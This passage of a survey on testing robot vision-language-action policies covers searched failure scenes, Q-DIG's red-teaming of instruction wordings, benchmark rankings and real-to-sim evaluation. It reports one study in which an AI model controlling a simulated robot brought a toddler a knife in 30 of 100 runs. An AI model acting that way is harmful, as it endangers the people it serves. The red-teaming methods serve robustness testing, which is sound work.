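| | Random | 29.2 | 39.4 | 37.8 | 48.7 |
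| | Failure-only | 27.9 | 38.5 | 24.8 | 29.8 |
| | Q-DEG | 54.8 | 51.3 | 36.9 | 56.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Clean | 96.2 | 94.8 | 86.7 | 93.8 |
| | Random | 56.3 | 82.3 | 68.8 | 78.1 |
| | Failure-only | 45.8 | 52.5 | 48.3 | 75.8 |
| | Q-DEG | 47.2 | 50.8 | 55.6 | 69.1 |
| π₀.₅ | Clean | 98.4 | 85.6 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
| | Random | 77.4 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 88.1 |
| | Failure-only | 55.0 | 49.4 | 69.2 | 58.0 |
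| | Q-DEG | 38.0 | 61.8 | 70.5 | 81.8 |

Q-DEG's largest gain, 44 points for π₀.₅, was on scenes from the same search that supplied the training data. Its gains on scenes from the other two methods ranged from 2 to 30 points and are better evidence of general robustness. Retraining on failures doesn't always help, though. After training on the failure-only scenes, π₀-fast did slightly worse even on held-out scenes of the same type.

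The methods found different numbers of usable scenes, so they also supplied different amounts of training data. This could explain some of Q-DEG's advantage for π₀.₅. It is a weaker explanation for OpenVLA-OFT, because the failure-only search found about as many scenes for that model as Q-DEG did. OpenVLA-OFT still reached 75.8% on the failure-only scenes after Q-DEG training, compared with 48.3% after training on scenes from the failure-only search itself, so the variety of the scenes probably mattered.

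For the test on a physical robot, Zhao and colleagues trained π₀.₅ in simulation to reach for a bowl at the centre of a table or next to a plate. They ran each search in simulation for 832 rollouts, retrained the model after each one, and gave each version 20 real attempts per task. The version trained without a search received the same amount of extra training on its original demonstrations. They report that the model trained with Q-DEG moved to the correct bowl more consistently, while the others often went to the same wrong spots, such as an empty area beside the bowl.

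An attempt succeeded if the gripper went around the rim of the correct bowl within three minutes, so the arm didn't have to lift anything. With twenty attempts, the success rate is also very uncertain. For 10 successes, the 95% interval is 30% to 70%. The experiment is evidence that the retraining carries over to hardware, but it doesn't test whether the scenes that caused failures in simulation would also cause them on a real table.

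### Q-DIG and the wording of instructions

Q-DIG searches over instructions and leaves the scene unchanged. Its method comes from *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024), which looked for varied prompts that make language models misbehave. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation for Robust Robot Policies* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the idea to robots by adding an image of the scene and feedback from rollouts.

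The archive has eight cells, one for each style of wording:

- step-by-step instructions
- rare or technical words
- phrasing suited to a human listener
- adverbs such as "gently"
- unneeded detail about the movement
- wordy reformulation
- slang
- references to senses the robot may lack

GPT-4o writes new versions of an instruction from the archive, given a picture of the scene and a target style. The policy attempts each version several times, and a language model classifies the version by style. A new version enters the archive if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the instruction already there.

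With s as the success rate, the score is

J = s(1 − s).

This score is highest when the policy succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. Srikanth and colleagues chose it to avoid wordings so strange that no robot could be expected to follow them. But a natural instruction also scores zero if the policy always fails on it, as it does under Q-DEG's zero rule.

They compared Q-DIG with plain rephrasing and Embodied Red Teaming. On LIBERO-Goal, Q-DIG's instructions covered 97% of the eight styles, compared with 36% for rephrasing and 33% for Embodied Red Teaming. This gap is unsurprising because only Q-DIG targets those styles. The three methods' instructions were about equally varied in wording, measured by shared words and phrases, but Q-DIG's varied more in meaning.

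Forty people ranked one instruction from each method by how human it sounded. Q-DIG had the best average rank, at 1.67, ahead of rephrasing at 2.10 and Embodied Red Teaming at 2.24. When people rated each instruction on a seven-point scale, Q-DIG was clearly ahead of Embodied Red Teaming but not of rephrasing. This check is useful because failures on natural-sounding instructions are more worrying than failures on contrived ones, but it doesn't show how often users would give such instructions.

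The team then attached the new instructions to existing demonstrations and retrained three models. The table shows average success rates (%) on LIBERO-Goal across the original instruction and two unseen instructions from each method.

| Model | Before | After rephrasing | After Embodied Red Teaming | After Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9 | 55.8 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| π₀.₅ | 76.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
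| GR00T-N1.6 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 49.4 |

Training on Q-DIG's instructions improved all three models, but Q-DIG was clearly the best source of training data only for GR00T-N1.6. It helped OpenVLA-OFT mainly with wordings of the type it trained on. Success on unseen Q-DIG instructions rose from 63.9% to 88.9%, while success on instructions from Embodied Red Teaming rose only from 66.2% to 66.9%. Training on rephrased instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success on the original instructions from 97.4% to 62.2%. The team suggests that untargeted rewordings led the model to overfit to irrelevant quirks of language, but π₀.₅ gained as much from rephrasing as from the two searches.

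On a real arm, the team tested four Q-DIG instructions for pushing a Coke can, with ten attempts each. The policy succeeded 0, 8, 5 and 10 times, compared with 4, 7, 4 and 10 times in simulation, so the simulation gave a fair idea of which wordings were risky. Q-DIG can include a wording that always works because any instruction can enter an empty cell, whatever its score. After retraining without the first two wordings, success rose from 0 to 7 on the first and from 8 to 9 on the second. Only the first gain is too large to put down to luck.

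### Why a searched failure rate isn't a rate in use

A search keeps the scenes that looked worst in a handful of attempts, and some of them looked bad by chance. Suppose the policy has a true failure rate of 25% in each of 1,000 scenes. The probability of exactly three failures in four rollouts is

4 × 0.25³ × 0.75 = 0.047.

About 47 of the scenes would appear to have a failure rate of 75%, although they are no harder than the rest. If the tester ran new rollouts in those 47 scenes, the failure rate would fall to about 25%.

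The problem remains when some scenes really are hard. Suppose 950 of the scenes have a true failure rate of 25% and 50 have a rate of 75%. About 45 of the easier scenes and 21 of the harder ones will show three failures in four runs. The tester will then have about 66 scenes with an observed failure rate of 75%, but their true failure rate will average 41%.

Q-DEG's results show this effect. Each scene in the random-variation set had between one and three failures in its four original rollouts, so its recorded success rate was at most 75%. When Zhao and colleagues ran the original π₀.₅ again on the held-out scenes, it succeeded 77.4% of the time. The published percentages are consistent with 42 scenes and four rollouts each, a small enough sample that the true rate could be a few points lower. But the original average could have reached 75% only if the policy had failed exactly once in every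 scene. Because the "before" column in the retraining table comes from the new rollouts, bad luck in the original ones doesn't inflate the gains.

Q-DEG's zero rule can also make very hard scenes look easier. A scene with a true failure rate of 95% has a 19% chance of at least one success in four attempts. If that happens, the search records a failure rate of 75% or lower. New rollouts correct this too.

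They don't make the result a rate in use, however, because the search still chose the scenes for their difficulty. The overall failure rate depends on how often each scene x occurs:

failure rate in use = Σ p(x) · q(x),

where p(x) is the share of attempts that take place in scene x and q(x) is the policy's failure rate there. A search estimates q(x) for a few bad scenes and doesn't estimate p(x) at all. If the policy fails 75% of the time with one arrangement of bowl and lamp, and that arrangement occurs once in 200 attempts, it adds less than 0.4 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

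The same caution applies when people choose the difficult cases. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 controlled a simulated robot and brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The team says that it designed its experiments to bring out failures and that the results don't reflect real-world rates. The result is still alarming, because a household robot shouldn't do this even once.

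### When to search and when to use a fixed list

Search has its clearest advantage over fixed lists in testing combinations of changes. Three settings for each of Q-DEG's 25 numbers would give about 850 billion scenes, too many for any fixed list to cover. *LIBERO-Plus* found that two changes together did more damage than their separate effects predicted, so leaving combinations untested is a serious gap. But a search covers only what its designer allows it to change. Q-DEG has no motion blur, so it could not have found UniVLA's collapse under motion blur. If a search finds no failures, the policy may be robust or the search may have stopped too early, whereas a fixed list at least records exactly which conditions the tester tried.

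A search doesn't have to take more rollouts than a fixed list of tests, and Q-DIG's 3,200 per model is well below the 10,030 altered tasks in *LIBERO-Plus*. However, a tester can run a fixed list all at once, while a search needs the results of each batch to choose the next. Each round also needs many rollouts, and the computing they take limited Srikanth and colleagues to 3 to 12 rounds of Q-DIG. A developer has to repeat the search after retraining, because the new policy may have different failures. On a physical robot, someone would have to set up every scene the search proposed, so testers would normally search in simulation or use a predictor such as RoboART to decide which conditions to build.

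Fixed lists are much better for comparing models. Before retraining, π₀-fast succeeded in 54.8% of rollouts on its Q-DEG scenes and π₀.₅ in 38.0% on its own. The search had chosen different scenes for each model, so these rates don't establish that π₀-fast is more robust. A tester could compare them more fairly by running both on the same scenes, preferably ones found by searching against a third model. Even then, the model that shares more weaknesses with the third one would be at a disadvantage.

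A buyer choosing between two robots, or a researcher tracking progress from year to year, should therefore rely mainly on a fixed list. Its score is clearly defined as the average success rate over the listed conditions. A developer about to release a robot has more reason to search, because a single repeatable failure can justify a delay or a repair even if nobody knows how common it is. Developers can also train on the published axes of a fixed list, as *LIBERO-Plus* did, while a new search looks for the remaining weaknesses.

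The two methods work well in sequence. Once a search has found a scene that causes a failure, the tester can confirm the failure with new rollouts and then return the lamp, the camera and each object to its usual place, one at a time. If the arm stops grabbing the mug only when the lamp goes back, the lamp's altered position is a likely cause, and the tester can add that position to the fixed list for every later model.

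## Tests under naturally occurring change

A developer who makes a policy robust to dimmed lamps and moved cameras hopes it will also work in a kitchen the developer did not plan for. Researchers first used image classifiers to test whether this kind of robustness carries over to unplanned changes, because running hundreds of classifiers on the same photographs takes little compute.

### Classifiers on new photographs

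In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers sorted images into the categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The synthetic conditions used existing photographs altered with noise, blur, simulated weather or pixel changes designed to cause errors. The natural conditions used unmodified images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure.

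A classifier that does well on the old photographs usually does well on the new ones too, so its accuracy on the new ones is a poor measure of robustness by itself. Taori and colleagues therefore fitted a curve β to 78 ordinary classifiers. Given a classifier's accuracy on the standard test, acc₁, the curve predicts its accuracy on the shifted test, acc₂. The effective robustness of a classifier f is how far it beats that prediction:

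ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

If ordinary classifiers that score 80% on the old photographs typically score 70% on the new ones, a classifier that scores 80% on the old and 73% on the new has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

The team then checked whether classifiers with high effective robustness to synthetic changes also had it on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs. The two were weakly correlated for noise, blur and similar corruptions (0.24) and almost uncorrelated for attacks (−0.05).

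But the classifiers showed little robustness on ImageNetV2. Among the more accurate ones, the best exceeded the curve by only one or two points, and with so little variation even a useful predictor would show a weak correlation. Still, Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with their other natural shifts. They also found that some single corruptions, such as brightness and Gaussian blur, tracked natural shifts better than the average over all corruptions. However, training a classifier on those corruptions made it only slightly more robust to new photographs.

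Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and it didn't always work. One classifier trained on 300 million images did slightly worse than the curve predicted.

Effective robustness can also make a poor classifier look good. Classifiers trained to resist pixel attacks beat the curve by 6.7 points on average when tested on nearly identical frames from the same video. But the ResNet-50 classifiers trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the ordinary version. They had lost so much accuracy on the standard test that the curve predicted very low accuracy on the frames. Similarly, a robot policy can look robust because it keeps a large share of its success rate when conditions change, even if that rate was low to begin with.

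### Where training on altered images helped

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, challenged the idea that synthetic alterations are useless for natural change. They collected ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet categories, including paintings, cartoons, toys and embroidery. They trained the same network in different ways, and the table shows the percentage of images each version got wrong.

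| Training | Ordinary photographs | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| With ten times as many labelled images | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| With random speckle noise | 8.1 | 62.1 |
| With two stronger kinds of alteration combined | 8.0 | 53.2 |

The stronger alterations were AugMix, which combines simple image operations at random, and DeepAugment, which distorts images by disturbing the internals of an image-processing network. Together they cut errors on renditions by almost 11 points but hardly changed errors on photographs. Taori and colleagues also found that this combination helps on renditions, where they measured an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

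Hendrycks and colleagues tested the same approach on a different natural change. They trained classifiers to identify types of business from pictures of shopfronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then tested them on shopfronts in France. Error rates roughly doubled, and none of the alterations helped much. Blurring or recolouring a picture doesn't reproduce the differences in architecture and design between French and North American shops.

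Synthetic tests seem to predict performance under natural change best when the synthetic change resembles the natural one. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 accidentally blurry photographs and found that performance on artificial blur tracked performance on these. By analogy, a blur test might well predict how well a robot performs with a smeared lens, but I wouldn't expect it to predict much about the robot's performance in an unfamiliar kitchen.

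All of these classifiers date from 2020 or earlier. Current robots use vision-language models trained on far more varied images, and variety in the training images helped most consistently in the older tests. The weak correlation may therefore not hold for these models. Robots also have to move, so they can fail in ways a classifier can't.

### RoboArena

In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven academic institutions tested robots without a shared list of scenes. Each institution had the same type of robot arm, from the DROID platform. An evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction and ran two policies one after the other, without knowing which was which. The evaluator had to match the starting conditions for the two runs but could change everything before the next pair.

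After each pair, the evaluator scored both policies from 0 to 100 for progress, said which was better and explained why. Evaluators often gave both policies the same progress score but still preferred one, for example because it moved more confidently.

The usual way to turn such preferences into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each policy an ability θ and sets the probability that A beats B to σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). An ability gap of 1 means that A wins 73% of the time. The model assumes that all comparisons take place under the same conditions, which is false here, so the team added the difficulty of the task:

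P(A beats B) = Σₜ νₜ · σ(θ_A + ψ_At − τₜ) · [1 − σ(θ_B + ψ_Bt − τₜ)].

The sum runs over groups of tasks that the program infers from the preferences alone. In group t, νₜ is the group's share of comparisons, τₜ is its difficulty, and ψ is a policy's particular strength or weakness there. Each term is roughly the chance that A does well and B doesn't. Suppose A does well 20% of the time on a hard group and B 10%. A then wins 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of comparisons and B wins 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. If A does well 99% of the time on an easy group and B 98%, A wins about 2% and B about 1%, so comparisons on very easy tasks do little to separate the policies.

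Atreya and colleagues' study covered seven policies and 612 paired comparisons. For each comparison, evaluators also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 rollouts. The researchers ranked the policies by average progress across all rollouts and used this ranking as the reference. Rankings from the paired comparisons matched the reference better than those from a conventional test of 17 fixed tasks with 44 attempts per policy, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good ranking. The strongest policy was a version of π₀-fast.

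This comparison favours RoboArena because its paired results and the reference ranking come from the same tasks, while the conventional test was used to predict results on tasks it did not include. A fairer check would rank the policies from comparisons at six institutions and use results from the seventh as the reference. The result still supports the narrower claim that 17 tasks in a few scenes don't represent the range of tasks researchers give a robot.

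RoboArena's scenes are also only partly natural. Researchers chose them without a list of axes, but they knew roughly what the robot could do, whereas people at home won't choose their instructions to suit it. Atreya and colleagues expect evaluators to choose harder tasks as policies improve, which keeps the comparisons informative but means that success rates from different years can't be compared.

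### How RoboDojo's tasks affect its ranking

RoboDojo, the benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on its harness, also has 18 tasks on physical robots. In *RoboDojo*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 30 policies in simulation and ten of them on hardware. The simulated tasks fall into five categories, and the overall result is the average across them. The table shows success rates in per cent for the four policies with the highest averages. The last column leaves out the Memory category.

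| Policy | Generalization | Precision | Long-Horizon | Memory | Open | Average | Average without Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA | 8.4 | 8.0 | 14.9 | 12.1 | 0.6 | 8.8 | 8.0 |
| Spatial Forcing | 9.3 | 10.6 | 14.6 | 4.1 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 9.0 |
| π₀.₅ | 8.2 | 5.5 | 14.7 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 6.9 | 7.5 |
| X-VLA | 6.8 | 12.0 | 9.8 | 3.6 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |

Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA leads only because of the Memory tasks. Without them, Spatial Forcing would be first by a point. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) lists 12 Generalization tasks, six Memory tasks and eight tasks in each of the other categories, so one Memory task counts for 1/30 of the average and one Generalization task for 1/60.

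A developer can raise the average score by training for a few tasks. Tang and colleagues ran 540 RoboDojo attempts before and after training a model on two of the tasks. Its successes rose from one to 21, and 15 of the 21 were on those two tasks. One of them, `general_pickup`, is in the Open category, which RoboDojo leaves out of its own training data to test unfamiliar requests. Once a model has trained on that task, its success there no longer measures how well it handles unfamiliar requests.

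GPT-6 Astra briefly led the simulated ranking. The newsletter Understanding Robots pointed out that it did very well on tasks that need general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. Adding a couple of precision tasks might have put another model first. The leaderboard has since separated systems like Astra from VLA models.

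### Randomised scenes and physical robots in RoboDojo

Half of the attempts on RoboDojo's Generalization tasks are designed perturbation tests, in which the program changes the background, lighting and target objects and adds up to 25 items of clutter. Scores, which include partial credit, fell steeply in these randomised scenes. Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA dropped from 22.0 points in standard scenes to 1.6 in randomised ones, and Spatial Forcing dropped from 21.3 to 7.0.

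Ten policies also ran on physical robots, so the published scores allow a rough check of whether randomised scenes predict real performance better than standard ones. The table gives the rank correlation, calculated from those scores, between each simulated measure and the physical-robot score.

| Simulated measure | Rank correlation with the real score |
|---|---|
| Average over all five categories | 0.58 |
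| Generalization tasks, standard scenes | 0.70 |
| Generalization tasks, randomised scenes | 0.76 |
| Share of the standard score kept in randomised scenes | 0.54 |

With ten policies, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.58 runs from about −0.1 to 0.9, so these four values can't be distinguished statistically. They are compatible with the view that success in altered scenes is worth measuring directly, but they don't support the idea that the share of its original success a policy keeps is a better guide than its success in those scenes.

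The real tests can't settle the matter, because RoboDojo standardises them. Fixed mounts hold the cameras and lamps in place, and an operator lines up the objects with a transparent image of the intended layout before each attempt. The real tasks also differ from the simulated ones, and the developers trained each policy separately on real demonstrations. Chen and colleagues say they did not design the benchmark to measure transfer between matched tasks.

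A few tasks also strongly affect the hardware ranking. InternVLA-A1 was eighth of the ten in simulation but second on hardware, with 13 successes in 180 attempts. Eleven came from stacking bowls and standing bottles upright. Without those two tasks, it would have two successes in 160 attempts, fewer than Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which had five but ranked below it. Expert operators steering the same robots succeeded every time, so the tasks were possible. The best policy, π₀.₅, succeeded in 12.8% of attempts.

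### Rebuilding real scenes in a simulator

In real-to-sim evaluation, a tester films a real setting, such as a kitchen table, turns the video into a simulated scene and runs the policy there as often as needed. The scene keeps whatever clutter and odd lighting the kitchen had, and the tester can reset it exactly.

In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such scenes with Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small coloured patches in 3D. A program adjusts the patches until pictures of them match the video frames. It can then draw the scene from any angle, including that of the moving camera on the robot's wrist. The team also extracted solid surfaces from the patches so a physics simulator could calculate contact. They scanned the robot separately and attached its patches to its joints. A separate model generated the movable objects from photographs. Each new scene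 required less than 20 minutes of human work.

The first results didn't rank policies reliably, mainly because the simulated images still differed slightly from real ones. The team therefore briefly trained each policy further on about 350 simulated demonstrations from 15 other scenes. They then compared simulated and real results in six scenes not used in this training, giving each policy 50 simulated and 20 real attempts per scene.

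The correlation between simulated and real scores averaged 0.9 over the six scenes, with a low of 0.81. Average scores in PolaRiS also correlated at 0.98 with the same policies' scores in RoboArena. However, Jain and colleagues list only four policies, and a correlation based on four points is weak evidence, as it was for the four axes in the Veo study. The agreement across several scenes and with RoboArena is therefore more convincing than any single figure.

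To compare this with LIBERO, the team trained the policies on 90 LIBERO tasks and ran each policy 4,500 times. Nearly all scored between 90% and 95%, although their performance on the real robot ranged from poor to good. The open video model Ctrl-World also did badly, because it often generated impossible events when the arm touched an object.

The LIBERO scenes in that comparison were unaltered. A direct test would run the same policies on an altered benchmark such as *LIBERO-Plus* and in many real kitchens. Existing results offer a hint at most. In *LIBERO-Plus*, π₀-fast does better than π₀ when all seven axes count equally, and RoboArena's evaluators also ranked a version of π₀-fast above the comparable version of π₀. But the RoboArena versions had different training, and two rankings of a pair of policies would agree half the time by chance.

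### Ropes and soft toys

Soft objects are harder to simulate than rigid ones. In *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025) had a robot pack a plush sloth into a box, thread a rope through a clip and push a rigid T-shaped block to a target. They modelled each object as a network of points joined by springs, and adjusted the stiffness of the springs until the model moved as the object did in a video of someone handling it.

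They trained four kinds of policy only on real demonstrations and tested versions saved at different stages of training. The simulated and real tests used the same starting positions: 20 for the toy, 27 for the rope and 16 for the block. The table shows the correlation between simulated and real success rates.

| Simulator | Toy | Rope | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.944 | 0.901 | 0.915 |
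| Without matching the camera's colours | 0.805 | 0.714 | 0.529 |
| Without fitting the physics to the object | 0.694 | 0.832 | 0.905 |
| IsaacLab, a standard simulator | Not tested | 0.237 | 0.649 |

The scans came from a phone, whose colours differ from those of the robot's cameras. Leaving that difference uncorrected hurt the results for the rope and the block more than getting the physics wrong. A tester who changes the colours of an uncorrected scan is also starting from an already altered scene.

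The high correlations are partly due to the choice of policies. Versions from early and late in training can differ greatly in skill, and even an imprecise test can distinguish a weak policy from a strong one. Some success rates in simulation were far from the real ones even where the trend was right.

Both studies compared different policies while keeping the simulated scene matched to the real one. They show that a simulated reconstruction of a table can be used to rank policies on the real table. A perturbation test also needs a simulated change, such as dimming a lamp, to lower success by as much as the real change does, and neither study shows this. Only the checks on RoboART and the Veo simulator made that comparison directly, and they covered changes the researchers had chosen.

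The extra training in PolaRiS creates another problem for perturbation tests because it made policies less sensitive to small visual differences. A retrained policy might pass a lighting test that the original would fail. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by training only on real data.

### What designers leave off the list

Fauna Robotics' walking robot could cross almost every surface the company tried, but it tripped on an "extremely high-friction, textured carpet", and the team then bought a lot of carpets. The company's chief technology officer described the incident to a panel, according to Understanding Robots.

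Although this is a single anecdote about a walking robot rather than a vision-language agent, tests of robot arms have the same gap. *LIBERO-Plus* can cover a table with hundreds of textures, but none of its seven axes changes friction, so a policy could score 100% and still drop a wet mug.

Understanding Robots gives two more examples of changes that would be hard to list in advance. Fetch Robotics tested warehouse robots in a simulation in which workers always walked to the nearest robot. Real workers didn't, and this greatly affected the system's performance. Some older robots from Agility Robotics occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually bent out of position. A designer who varies only properties of the scene would miss both the workers' habits and the robots' age.

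Natural tests can also show which changes occur together. A kitchen at night may have a dim lamp, reflections in the window and a tired user who mumbles. A designed test could include each of these, but the designer would have to guess how often they occur together.

Once someone has found a factor like the carpet, designed tests can include it. A company can run the same robot over several carpets and measure the effect. Natural tests are therefore good for finding new factors to vary, and designed tests for checking that a repair worked.

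### Causes, repeats and rare events

Natural tests rarely reveal the cause of a failure. Atreya and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to vary a single condition in RoboArena, and they recommend smaller controlled tests for that purpose.

They also used language models to sort the recorded tasks into categories and describe the lighting and clutter, so a researcher can compare, say, bright scenes with dim ones. A difference between the two can suggest a cause but not establish it. If most of the dim scenes came from one laboratory, its camera or choice of tasks could explain the difference.

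Tests are also difficult to repeat exactly, because a banana ripens and the sunlight changes. In RoboArena, conditions only have to stay the same for the two runs in a pair. That is enough to tell which policy did better, but not to determine a month later whether a retrained policy has overcome the same failure.

Waiting for rare scenes to occur can take many attempts. If a risky arrangement of objects occurs once in 200 attempts, a tester needs 598 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, because 0.995⁵⁹⁸ is about 0.05. According to Understanding Robots, the startup Pantograph needed a day and a half to complete 160 trials on six robots. At that pace, 598 attempts would take more than five days, and a single encounter would be little evidence of how often the robot fails there. Testers cannot wait for dangerous scenes, such as a toddler near a knife, to occur, so they have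 to build them in simulation or with props.

Reconstructing real scenes in simulation could combine the two kinds of test. After a failure in a real kitchen, a tester could scan the room, confirm that the policy also fails in the simulated copy, and then change the lamp, the table and the bowl one at a time. This should work best for visible causes. PolaRiS uses the simulator's default settings for contact and leaves users to estimate each object's mass. A simulated copy of the room where Fauna's robot tripped could therefore reproduce the carpet's pattern perfectly, but the robot might still cross it without tripping.
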